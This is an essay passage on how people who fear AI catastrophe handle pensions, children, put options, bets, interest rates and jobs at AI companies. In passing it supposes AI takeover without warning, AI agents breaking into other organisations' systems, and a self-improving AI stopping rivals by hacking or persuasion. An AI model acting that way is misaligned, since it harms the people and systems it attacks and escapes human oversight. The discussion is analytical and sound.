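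Saving too little can also do more harm than saving too much. Someone who saves £400 a month and dies in a catastrophe has missed some meals out and holidays. If she had saved nothing and lived, she might have been poor for thirty years. Ellsberg paid nothing into RAND's retirement plan and lived to 92. With log utility, the model always recommends that a person with no other retirement income save something, however small her chance of survival. It does so because it treats spending nothing in retirement as infinitely bad, which exaggerates a sensible worry.

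### Whether to have children

The argument that people who really feared AI catastrophe would not have children relies on the premise that a child's life is worth starting only if it is likely to be long.

Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston, wrote in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024) that she thinks a reasonably happy life that ends early is clearly better than never being born. Most children seem to her to enjoy life from about the age of one, so she thinks even five, ten or twenty years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans did not last much longer. The Indian doctor came to the same view. He intends to marry and have children, though he thinks they will probably not live past childhood. He wrote that he would still rather have lived even if he had died at five.

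Not everyone accepts this. Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for a person than never having existed, since someone who is never born misses nothing. Wise's children were also answering their mother, which may have affected what they said. Some people want children only if they can expect the children to outlive them. One reader of Mowshowitz's advice said he would love to have healthy children but would not, because he did not want them to die early. He may agree that a short life is worth living and still not want to watch his child die. He and the doctor share a belief about AI but differ about what makes a life worth starting, so a critic can't call either of them inconsistent.

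Parents whose estimate of the risk is in the middle of the range hardly need the argument that short lives are worth living. If the risk before 2100 is 25% and is the same every year, a child born in 2026 has about a 93% chance of reaching 18 without a catastrophe. If the risk is 95%, the chance is about 49%. By most estimates, a child's odds of reaching adulthood before modern medicine were not much better than that, though parents then had less choice about having children. For someone who agrees with Bloom's professor, the chance is about 1%, and only the view that short lives are worth living can justify having a child.

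Growiec and Prettner's model suggests that the belief does weaken one motive for having children. People who want something of themselves to outlast their own death can't rely on children for that if everyone dies together. Other motives remain. Mowshowitz, who told worried readers that they should still have children, said that children make their parents' world better even if it ends, give parents hope and something to protect, and make other people take them more seriously. He would reconsider the advice only for a very small number of people uniquely placed to help with the problem.

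#### Suffering

Wise acknowledges that her argument assumes the worst outcome is death. She had not properly thought through the possibility of a dystopia or torture, and told undecided readers that they should. Some people who expect powerful AI take this possibility seriously and call it an s-risk, short for suffering risk. One reader of Mowshowitz's advice was averse to having children because of it. He thought that choosing to stay alive and accept the risk was different from imposing it on someone new.

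If AI were likely to cause extreme suffering, that would be a much stronger reason against having children than extinction is, because an early death cuts a good life short, while extreme suffering could make a life bad overall. People mainly disagree about how likely this is. A few researchers consider such outcomes, called s-risks, not much less likely than extinction from AI, while others think it very unlikely that people now alive would suffer in this way.

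Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of s-risk, which covers any outcome with suffering on a vast scale. The suffering may be that of animals on other planets, or of software that can feel pain. By one common definition, a thousand copies of the present Earth would qualify because they would contain a thousand times as much suffering, though the average person would be no worse off. A prospective parent needs to know how likely *her child* is to suffer horribly, and she can't learn that from a high estimate of s-risk. She has reason to ask people who quote such estimates which outcomes they count.

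#### Work and the parents' wishes

People who work on AI safety have another reason to hesitate, because a baby takes time from work they think might save everyone. Wise considers two answers legitimate. People may say that they are allowed to make major personal decisions as they like, even if their work suffers, or that the work matters more to them than fulfilment at home. Wise doubts that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive, and suggests spending a lot on childcare as a compromise. She also thinks it would damage the field if giving up children became a way to signal dedication.

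The charge encourages people to forgo children as a signal of sincerity. If colleagues and critics treat a childless researcher as more sincere than a parent, childlessness becomes a way to look sincere and stops being good evidence of what anyone believes.

#### Delay

Many people put off deciding whether to have a child. One father wrote on a forum that he and his wife had indefinitely shelved plans for a second child, whom they both badly wanted, in 2020, when he came to expect powerful AI much sooner. He had also opted out of his workplace pension and was spending two-thirds of his time in San Francisco while his wife and first child lived in Boston. A few years earlier, he wrote, he would have been looking to settle down in Boston even if his work suffered somewhat.

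His case is strong evidence of sincerity, because he gave up something he wanted and gained nothing by saying so on a forum. It also shows that a mistaken decision against having children is harder to reverse than a mistaken decision to stop saving for a pension. A saver who stops for six years can start again and make up some of the difference, but a couple in their late thirties who decided against a child in 2021 may not get another chance.

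Waiting to have children makes sense if a couple will know much more about the risk by the end of the wait. If a 25% risk of catastrophe is spread evenly to 2100, the chance in any five years is about 2%, so five quiet years would barely change the odds for a child. The couple might learn more from seeing whether companies manage to control AI systems more capable than people, or whether governments agree on limits. Couples who expect such news soon have a reason to wait, if they still have time to have children. But if no catastrophe comes, a couple left childless by the delay may regret it for the rest of their lives.

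Demographers also see people delay or forgo children for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. Swissinfo's *Recul des naissances* reports that uncertainty about AI, mostly fear for jobs, may be adding to the fall in births in Europe. Switzerland is down to 1.29 children per woman. After the 2008 financial crisis, couples postponed births and some caught up later, but each postponement raises the chance that a couple runs out of time. The Straits Times' *Why so few babies?* describes an American couple who had spent five years planning for a baby and paused in 2025 because of fires, politics and unvaccinated classmates. AI was not among their reasons. Childlessness is therefore about as hard to interpret as a failure to save for a pension, since most people who delay having children are not thinking about AI catastrophe.

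#### Parents who already have children

Many parents learned about the risk only after their children were born. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report from three weeks after Coxon's resignation, begins with Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's elementary school when she read posts by AI insiders about human extinction and stopped walking. A parent in her position has not contradicted herself, because she decided to have children before she believed in the risk and cannot undo that decision.

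Some parents who fear AI catastrophe bring up their children differently because of it. Wise has moved towards "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food for winter and the grasshopper sings all summer. Her family travels more, even in term time, and does more things for fun. Her children go to school, because she doubts they would be happier out of it. She wonders how much good it does to prepare children for careers that may not exist, but she also does not want to be a crackpot who leaves hers unprepared for a fairly normal future. She tells them little about the danger and is trying to keep them away from AI chatbots for now.

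Wallace (2025) reported in *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, a New York magazine article, that people who dread AI and people who welcome it were both preparing for it, starting with their children. To outsiders, a family that takes an extra holiday because the parents fear extinction looks the same as one that does so because the parents think AI will soon make exam results worthless.

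## Should someone who fears AI catastrophe bet against the market?

Someone who fears AI catastrophe could act on that fear by saving a little less for old age. The economist Tyler Cowen, of George Mason University, wants worried people to go further and buy put options, contracts that pay their holder if a share or index falls below a set price by a set date.

In an August 2026 Marginal Revolution post, *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen advised people who fear AI catastrophe to keep most of their money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if the market collapses. He argued that most bad scenarios include a period of catastrophe and great worry, when they could sell the puts at a large profit well before everyone died. If that period never came, they could think of the money as spent on a mistaken insurance policy.

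This version of the challenge avoids several of the usual problems with betting on a crash. The investor doesn't borrow, she can't lose more on the puts than she paid for them, and her shares still gain if AI makes the economy boom. Mark Spitznagel, whose firm sells similar insurance against sharp falls, told Fortune (2024) that it exists so that clients can hold more shares.

Cowen says that few worried people, if any, buy such puts, and he suspects that deep down they realise "it really won't be that bad after all". He judges their beliefs by their shorts, which are positions that gain when prices fall. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he wrote. He doesn't treat the shares they own as evidence of what they believe, because a person can buy shares for entirely mistaken reasons and still earn a normal return.

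### Ten replies that Cowen rejects

Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (October 2024) describes the answers Cowen got when he asked worried people about shorting the market. These were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, many of whom worry about AI. He admired how quickly they mastered new subjects but said he had never met one who understood finance equally well. He listed ten of their replies as plainly wrong, though he allowed that better versions might exist. He answered the first and left the others as an exercise. The remaining answers in this table come from his later posts or follow from his argument.

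| Reply | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why should I have to gamble? | For someone with these views, it is hedging. |
| My friends and I made a lot of money on Nvidia, so the evidence already favours me. | Nvidia's rise shows that AI is valuable, not that it is dangerous. |
| I don't know how to short the market, and amateurs shouldn't. | The buyer of a put can lose only its price, and an AI system can explain the rest. |
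| Did the stock market predict Hitler and the Second World War? | If investors overlook disasters, insurance against them is cheap. |
| I can't cash in if the world ends suddenly. | Most scenarios include earlier alarms. |
| I don't know when the world will end. | Buy new puts every year. |
| I can earn much more by holding Nvidia. | Hold both. |
| I'm not buying shares anyway. | Avoiding shares prevents a loss but earns nothing from a crash. |
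| What do I need money for if the world is ending? | For the troubles that come before the end. |
| If the world doesn't end, things will be great. | Then nobody will miss the price of the puts. |

Cowen also said he had never heard anyone reply that they would study finance and look for a workable way to short the market, or that they would wait until AI was good enough to advise them. He found the lack of the second reply especially odd, since these people expect AI to become powerful enough to destroy humanity.

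Most of these answers are sound, but the ones about sudden endings and the use of money are weaker because they depend on what the worried person expects to happen before a catastrophe.

### When a put would help

A put option helps its holder only if share prices fall while people can still trade, somebody honours the contract, and money is still useful. A clearing house guarantees exchange-traded options, so the holder is largely protected if one seller goes bankrupt, but not if the financial system collapses.

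| What happens | Do shares fall in time? | Does anyone honour the contract? | Is money useful? | Does a put help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over without warning | No | No | No | No |
| Shares boom until the takeover | No | No | Only beforehand | No |
| AI-run companies prosper while people lose their jobs and influence | No | Yes | Very | No |
| AI helps to start a nuclear war | Yes | Probably not | Hardly | No |
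| A deadly attack using AI frightens governments into halting the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investors come to expect catastrophe a few years ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the end | Yes |

Cowen's argument is about the last two cases. Humanity survives the attack that leads to a halt, so someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still buy puts because she expects such an attack. Someone who thinks extinction is very likely has no reason to buy puts if she expects it to happen in one of the first four ways.

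Economists say that a person's utility is state-dependent when the same money is worth more to her in some outcomes than in others. Suppose a bet costs c if an event doesn't happen and wins X if it does. Let p be her credence in the event, and m the value to her of a pound if it happens, compared with a pound if it doesn't. She should accept the bet when

p × m × X > (1 − p) × c

An observer who sees her accept or refuse learns something about p and m together but can't separate them. For example, a woman might pay £300 a year for home insurance that would pay out £300,000 after a fire, although she thinks the chance of a fire that year is only one in 2,000. The policy is worth buying because money would be worth more than twice as much to her if her house had burned down. An observer who assumed that m was 1 would wrongly infer that she puts the chance of a fire at one in 1,000 or more.

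Extinction distorts the inference in the opposite direction. After extinction m is zero, so no winnings would make the bet worthwhile, even for someone 99% sure that extinction is coming. Cowen accepts this, which is why he tells people to cash in beforehand. But the value of money during a panic that ends in extinction is also uncertain, because the holder might have five good years to spend it or only two weeks when the shops are empty.

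### What credence would justify the price

The price of a put matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index stands at 100 and a one-year put that pays if the index falls below 60 costs 0.50. If alarm about AI sends the index to 30, the put is worth 30, or 60 times what it cost. Someone who had spent $5,000 on these puts would have $300,000.

The real price of such a put depends on how much traders expect shares to move. If they expect swings of 30% a year, the standard pricing formula gives about 0.42, ignoring interest. The VIX, the best-known gauge of expected swings in American shares, was much lower, at 15.85, on 24 August 2026 (Kass 2026, *Monday's After-Hours Advancers and Decliners*). But the VIX covers only the next month, and sellers charge far more for crash protection than it would suggest.

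At 60 to 1, the woman breaks even if the yearly chance of an AI crash in which she could sell her puts is about one in 60. Other considerations change that threshold:

| Assumption | Yearly chance of a usable AI crash that justifies the price |
|---|---|
| The put pays only in an AI crash, and money keeps its value | 1.7% |
| Ordinary crashes repay half the cost on average | 0.8% |
| The same, and money is worth twice as much to her in the crash | 0.4% |
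| Ordinary crashes repay half the cost, but money is worth a tenth as much | 8.3% |

Someone who sees a 25% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, with the same risk every year, puts the annual risk at about 0.4%. Even if an orderly market crash came before every catastrophe, catastrophes alone would barely justify buying puts under the most favourable of these assumptions. She has a better reason to buy them if she expects frightening accidents that humanity survives to be several times as common as catastrophes. Many worried people expect such accidents, and Cowen can fairly ask them why they don't hold puts.

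His challenge is much harder to answer for people who expect disaster soon. Shlegeris gave maybe a 20% chance that AI problems would end normal life within a year. If he had time to sell in just one in twelve of those disasters, puts at this price would be worth buying even under the least generous of the first three assumptions. He could still reply that he would rather spend his time and money on preventing the disaster, or that he expects no time to sell.

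### Expecting a boom first

Cowen's August post was a reply to the science writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously and sees a smaller but real risk that it kills everyone. Chivers concluded that shorting would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died. He would be right if these were the only possible outcomes. Cowen's answer, to buy puts and hold shares with the rest of the money, makes sense only if Chivers also sees some chance of a crash that people survive for a while.

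Most worried people seem to agree with Chivers about the boom. The journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote that the investment advice he gets from people concerned about AI safety is mostly to buy. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), he recalled that buying Nvidia, which makes the chips that train AI systems, had paid off well, and that a job at Anthropic with shares would have paid off too. He explained that the safety view has two parts, that AI will become transformative and that this might lead to human extinction. The first part matters most to an investor, for whom the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias nevertheless thought it "a little embarrassing" that the safety view was not easier to distinguish from optimism about AI.

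Someone who bought Nvidia shares in 2019 because she thought AI would become powerful and dangerous did bet on her beliefs. But an enthusiast who thought AI would be powerful and harmless made the same bet, so the purchase doesn't show whether she believed in the danger. Such purchases are some evidence that worried people understood the power of AI earlier than most investors, which matters when critics cite market prices against them.

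Cowen overstates his case when he calls every long position easy. Shares in one company can fall a long way, and Cowen noted in The Free Press that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026. Yglesias also knows prominent safety advocates who recommend buying large amounts of call options, which pay only if the market rises steeply. Because the buyer loses everything she paid if the boom doesn't come, buying them is a real test of belief in the boom, though not of belief in catastrophe.

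Short positions are ambiguous as well. Mint's *Skeptical investors are hunting for ways to short the AI frenzy* draws on interviews with several investors who were betting against AI companies. One hedge-fund manager had shorted Nvidia because he thought its customers would cut their spending on chips. These investors mostly doubt that AI will earn enough to justify its cost, but a critic who saw only their trades could mistake them for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

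Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces a post from the blog Model Thinking that models how a worried investor should divide her money between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares. If she thinks doom more likely, she cares less about the future and spends more now, but she divides what remains in the same way. The best mix depends on the assets' returns and risks while she is alive, and a high p(doom) changes neither. The model therefore gives worried people no reason to short the market outright. It can't settle whether they should own puts, because it assumes that the risks of shares stay the same over time, and Cowen's argument is about a crash on the way to catastrophe.

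### Would anyone have time to cash in?

One of Cowen's critics on Twitter argued that AI systems will already control all infrastructure by the time any humans start worrying about a takeover. Cowen replied in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that the critic was a human already worrying about one. He thought it absurd to foresee disaster and also expect investors to notice nothing as incidents multiplied. He added that someone who buys puts with her savings and dies before she can sell them loses no enjoyment, because she wasn't going to spend that money anyway.

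The argument works against anyone who claims that nobody else will ever become worried. But Cowen also needs other people's worry to lower share prices, and the evidence on that is mixed. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a blog post describing a fictional scenario in which AI causes mass unemployment and a financial crisis in 2028. The post briefly shook Wall Street, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026), although Cowen himself dismissed its economics. A real disaster could surely move prices too.

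However, alarm about AI has mostly moved some prices and not others. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that early in 2026, fears about what AI would do to software companies left their shares a third below the previous year's peak, while the S&P 500 was just short of a record. A put option on the whole index would have paid nothing. The VIX, a measure of expected volatility in the S&P 500, was also not at panic levels that August, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

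Cowen answers that if worried people don't know which shares to short, the risk can't be very systemic. He is right that the harms so far have not been. In *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he called an estimate of $100 billion a year in extra costs realistic and rather modest, and complained that worried people seldom express their fears as a share of GDP. That sum is about 0.1% of the world economy. But if most troubles on the way to catastrophe are this size, a put option that pays only if the index falls by 40% will expire worthless during each of them.

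Investors can bet on these smaller harms directly. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* notes that fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped raise the price of cybersecurity shares. CrowdStrike shares, for example, more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times the company's expected earnings. An adventurous investor could also buy contracts that pay if regional banks, which hackers often target, default on their debts. Such bets would show that someone takes AI hacking seriously, but they would be little evidence of whether she expects extinction.

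#### Timing

Uncertain timing is a strong reason not to short shares outright. If a woman shorts an index at 100 and it doubles before it crashes, she has lost as much as she bet, and her broker will probably have closed the position before the crash. Puts avoid this problem. If she renews them each year and the crash comes in year twelve, she has paid for twelve sets and can collect on the last. She only needs to estimate the yearly chance of a crash, so "I don't know when" is a weak reply. "Probably not for thirty years" is a better one, since she would have to pay for new puts every year until then.

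Cowen says that nobody needs a ten-year option, but one-year puts protect against a sudden fall, not a slow one. Suppose the index falls by 20% a year for three years, from 100 to 80, 64 and then 51. Each January the woman buys a put that pays if the index drops more than 40% below its level at the time. She collects nothing, though the market has lost about half its value. She could buy puts that pay after smaller falls, but those cost more. Other hedges can be expensive too. One fund that holds contracts on the future level of the VIX lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years.

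The blogger at Strange Loop Canon at first agreed with Cowen that a worried person could keep renewing long-dated puts. He reasoned that people who stay out of the market must believe both that they are right and that they can't convince anyone else. By the end of the post he had changed his mind, concluding that someone who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on but can still try to persuade people.

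If the last day before an AI catastrophe would look like any other, worried people can defend not betting against the market, but their warnings become harder to evaluate. Events couldn't prove the warnings right in time to help anyone, so listeners have to judge them by the arguments alone. People who instead expect escalating accidents can offer better evidence, but they have less excuse for owning no hedge at all.

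### Cowen's own positions

Cowen is reluctant to say that investors should never be short overall (positioned to gain if the market falls), but he comes close. His advice is consistent with that view, since a person who owns $300,000 of shares and $5,000 of puts still gains when the market rises moderately. But if only short positions are evidence of what people believe, an investor's decision to avoid them tells us little about his beliefs.

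Cowen can reasonably reply that he thinks current prices don't support predictions of doom, and that someone who agrees with the market has nothing to bet on. His colleague Bryan Caplan made a similar point against him in a dispute about other forecasts. In Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, Caplan noted that a person who predicts low unemployment needn't buy shares, because share prices may already reflect that prediction. This excuses people from betting if their fears match what investors already expect, but not if they think investors are ignoring a serious danger.

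But Cowen does have opinions he could bet on. He thinks AI hacking will probably cost less than people fear, and those fears are part of the reason investors value CrowdStrike at nearly 200 times its expected earnings. By his own test, he should consider shorting it. He might answer that the shares are popular for other reasons, that they could double again before they fall, and that amateurs shouldn't short individual companies. These are good reasons, and nobody would conclude from them that he secretly expects a wave of hacking. They also resemble several of the replies he rejected.

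He also asked, half-jokingly, that people who express despair about AI safety add a footnote with an estimated percentage of GDP. But when he wrote in The Free Press that some major AI companies might go bankrupt, he declined to give a probability because he was not there to give investment advice. People worried about AI are entitled to some of the same ordinary caution.

### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

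A pessimist can't collect winnings after extinction, but two people can avoid this problem if the optimist pays first. In 2017 Caplan, who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, paid Yudkowsky $100. If the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) quotes the central term, which is that the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface on that date. A future in which AI rules over living people would therefore count as a win for Caplan.

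For Yudkowsky this is a loan that extinction cancels. Doubling in thirteen years is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. (Caplan counts twelve years, which would make it 5.9%.) Suppose that Yudkowsky, if he were sure of surviving, would think $100 in 2017 worth the same as $147 in 2030, which is growth of 3% a year. He would then gain from the bet if

(1 − p) × 200 < 147

where p is his credence that the world will end by 2030. That holds when p is above about 27%, and a hasty observer might conclude that Yudkowsky's credence was at least that high.

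But extinction would cancel a bank loan too. If Yudkowsky could borrow at 3% above inflation, he would owe a bank $147 in 2030, compared with the $200 he would owe Caplan. The bank loan is better however likely he thinks extinction is, even at 99%. As a way to get money to spend before extinction, the bet is attractive only to someone who would otherwise pay a real interest rate above 5.5%.

Caplan's side of the bet is just as hard to interpret. Investing his $100 at a 3% real return until 2030 would have given him $147 if the world survived and nothing he could use if it didn't. The bet gives him $200 or nothing. So even if Caplan secretly expected extinction, he would prefer the bet for money he meant to keep until 2030, provided he trusted Yudkowsky to pay. The amounts are weak evidence of how likely either man thought extinction was. The bet is informative mainly because each man publicly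 agreed to a date that would determine whether he was wrong.

In 2026 Greg Colburn accepted similar terms. Caplan paid him $250, and Colburn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists at the start of 2030. Doubling in less than four years means a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. For someone who values later money as in the example above, this is worthwhile only if the chance of the world ending by 2030 is about 45% or more. If Colburn could borrow at a lower rate, he accepted a loan that was worse by perhaps $220 over the period, presumably to make a public point.

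Caplan added that he has never met a worried person who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a reasonable challenge to people who put the chance of early extinction at 95%. But someone who puts it at 20% has, by her own estimate, an 80% chance of having to repay the debt, possibly after losing her job to AI. Few lenders will give anyone large sums to spend on holidays anyway.

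### Betting on survival

Simon Lermen has suggested that someone who fears AI catastrophe should bet on governments adopting protective policies, such as an American moratorium on new data centres or a serious agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. She would win if the policy passed, which would also make her more likely to live to spend the money. If it failed, she would lose her stake in a future she was less likely to survive.

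Suppose everyone, including her, puts the chance of a moratorium at 10%, and a contract that pays $1 if it passes costs 10 cents. An ordinary bettor expects to break even. The worried woman thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving if the moratorium passes and 60% if it doesn't. If she counts money only where she survives, she should be willing to pay up to about 14 cents:

0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.14

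Betting on a moratorium allows a worried person to act on her belief and possibly gain from it. The bet is much less useful for measuring that belief, because a critic can't tell whether she bought the contract because she fears AI or because she thinks a moratorium is more likely than others do. If many people bought the contract out of fear, its price would also overstate the chance of a moratorium.

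Forum readers objected that money staked on a bet can't be spent on campaigning until the bet ends, and that every dollar bet on a moratorium gives somebody on the other side of the bet a small reason to oppose it. One reader doubted that money is most valuable after a good policy passes. If the policy solves the problem, an extra dollar for safety work achieves little, whereas it achieves most while the outcome is still in doubt. Another noted that if AI served everybody, people might need money for few things.

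### Interest rates as evidence

A critic can look for belief in AI catastrophe among investors as a group instead of testing one person's trades. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it should show up in long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect extinction have no reason to save, so either belief would make lenders scarce and raise interest rates. They consider share prices a poor gauge because rapid growth might raise them, the prospect of extinction would lower them, and higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

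The size of the effect depends heavily on what investors expect. The saving model assumes that each doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction. If growth is normally 2% a year and people have no other reason to prefer spending sooner, the real interest rate is 2%.

| What lenders expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Normal growth | 2% |
| 25% chance of extinction by 2100, the same risk each year | 2.4% |
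| 10% chance in the coming year that growth reaches 30% | 4.2% |
| 10% chance of extinction in the coming year | 13% |
| 99% chance of extinction within ten years, the same risk each year | about 62% |

If every lender had the median p(doom) from the Summit on Existential Security, interest rates would rise by less than half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from the many other influences on them. The rise would be obvious if lenders instead shared the forecast of Bloom's professor.

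Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with data up to 2022. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields on inflation-linked government bonds preceded faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. They call this suggestive, since the observations overlap and a correlation can have other causes. They also found that rates rose when forecasters expected more growth or when a burst of valuable patents gave investors reason to expect it, and they found similar results using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. This is decent evidence about ordinary changes in growth. Nobody has observed growth of 30% a year or human extinction, so the argument about those cases depends on theory. The theory gets some support from the Cold War surveys, in which people who feared nuclear war saved less.

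The economist Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects to the theory because growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If AI makes future goods so much better that a dollar buys more satisfaction later than it does now, people will want to save more, and rates could fall. A seventy-year-old, for example, might well save for a cure for ageing that AI could soon discover. The objection weakens the inference from low interest rates to slow progress, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because no one would be alive to buy the better goods.

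Interest rates reflect what investors believe, and worried people think most investors are wrong. A worried person could therefore take out a long-term loan at a fixed rate. If other investors come to share her fear, rates will rise and her cheap loan will become valuable. If they never do, she will still have had the money to spend before the catastrophe she expects. This trade doesn't require her to convince anyone or to collect a payout after a catastrophe, so it is a better challenge to near-certain pessimists than Cowen's challenge to buy puts.

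Yields on ten-year inflation-linked American government bonds were negative in 2021 and mostly between 1.5% and 2.5% in 2024 and 2025, about as high as in the mid-2000s, when hardly any investors were thinking about AI. These yields are hard to reconcile with a widespread expectation of either explosive growth or extinction within ten years. In autumn 2026 the podcaster Liron Shapira, who regularly argues that AI may doom humanity, discussed Cowen's challenge with the writer Robert Wright. The topic list for the episode, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, includes "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me", which sounds like a concession.

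Households can make a small version of the interest-rate trade with a mortgage. A woman who fears AI catastrophe can fix her rate for thirty years and repay as slowly as her lender allows. This lets her borrow cheaply and leave much of the repayment to years she may not live to see. A critic who inspects her finances will think she expects to be making payments in 2056.

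## Can someone work at an AI company and sincerely fear what it builds?

Having a pension or a mortgage doesn't affect whether AI kills anyone, but working at an AI company might. Someone who trains new models at OpenAI or Anthropic and says that such models could kill everyone is being paid to bring that outcome closer. Many people who would excuse that person's retirement savings find the job much harder to excuse.

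*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, compares AI developers with bridge builders. Bridge engineers generally aim to keep the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years below 1 in 100,000. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and added cheerfully that this leaves a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything goes fine. His lower figure is 10,000 times the bridge engineers' limit. If a bridge had that chance of killing even one person, governments would close it immediately.

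Safety staff at the companies do not claim to have the danger under control. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, wrote after Coxon's resignation that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc, who reported his remarks, called the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap", because nobody in it believes they can stop alone.

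Staying at an AI company is weak evidence that someone doesn't fear what it builds, since an AI that killed everyone would kill former employees too. Critics have a stronger case that working there is wrong, because someone who sincerely believes the warning needs a good reason to help build the technology. People who take these jobs usually offer one or more of four reasons.

### Four reasons for taking the job

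The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He joined even though he thought that technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. He also thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

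#### Someone else will build it

This argument assumes that other developers would build dangerous AI almost as soon if this person or company stopped, and that it is acceptable to do harmful work if somebody else would do it instead. Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that it was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that even if the result wasn't good for humanity, he would like to be alive to see it.

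Carlsmith rejects that version of the argument, but he thinks the only viable justification for developing superintelligence now is that someone else may do it instead. He does not think its medical and economic benefits justify the risk. He also considers the objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting but all would do better if nobody did. On this objection, if the companies reason alike, each should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow, which is to stop. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will continue regardless of what others do, so they would not match Anthropic's restraint.

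The central question is whether these competitors mean what they say. In the thread that Yeniçağ translated, Coxon argued that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of AI development. He thought that anyone who accepts the race as a given needs extraordinary confidence that there is no better course.

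Many engineers say that China would not stop building AI if they did. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that OpenAI's founders did not give this reason when they started the company. They also think that someone who expected a disaster whether America or China won would at least mention an international treaty. This is a fair test of the excuse, and Carlsmith passes it because he supports a global, enforced halt to superintelligence development until people understand how to build it safely.

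#### Safety research needs the best models

The second justification assumes that the most dangerous behaviour appears mainly in the most capable systems, that insiders can study those systems better than outsiders can, and that somebody will use what the insiders learn. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), career advice from 80,000 Hours, a charity that grew out of effective altruism, broadly accepts this justification. A safety researcher inside a company may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators. The charity substantially revised its advice in 2024.

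*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, disputes the last assumption. An employee who makes an important discovery about alignment may have signed an agreement that stops her from sharing it outside the company. The post also questions whether one extra researcher would improve the odds much, even if she resisted the pressures of working there.

People who want to work on AI safety outside the companies have more options than they used to. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes in Britain and the United States, non-profit groups that test models for dangerous abilities, and university laboratories. If the companies gave these groups the same access as their own staff, this reason for joining would be much weaker.

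#### Careful people should lead

Goedecke explains why this argument is so persuasive to people in the field. Many of them expect the first AI that can really improve itself to pull far ahead of all others, and then stop rival projects by hacking them, persuading them or destroying their data centres. Anyone who believes this and thinks they can build a safe system has a reason to work day and night to finish first.

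The argument holds only if the careful company is more likely than its rivals to make the technology safe, and if the benefit of its care outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race. On safety, Carlsmith offers little reassurance. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he knew, which he summed up as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He believed every developer heading toward superintelligence was on track to make that bet or a worse one.

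He still judged Anthropic better for the world than not, mainly because it might set good standards, publish alarming findings and support regulation. The world looked worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he conceded that this thought experiment can mislead, because it should account for what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing and how much the company has intensified competition. Coxon, who knew the company from the inside, was less impressed. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) quotes him describing an "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that helps people there justify pressing ahead.

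#### Insiders can change the company

According to 80,000 Hours, an employee can sometimes act as part of an organisation's conscience by complaining, blowing the whistle or resigning. It doubts this will work in many cases, and advises readers not to make it a main reason for joining. Its later page *What should you do next?* is more emphatic, telling staff at the leading companies that their influence is rare and may soon disappear. It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees objected to the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led its governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, founded a forecasting group and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario.

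In two of the three examples, the influence came after the person had left, so the examples support working at an AI company for a while better than they support staying. 80,000 Hours also says the companies helped bring about the American executive order on safe AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### What one recruit changes

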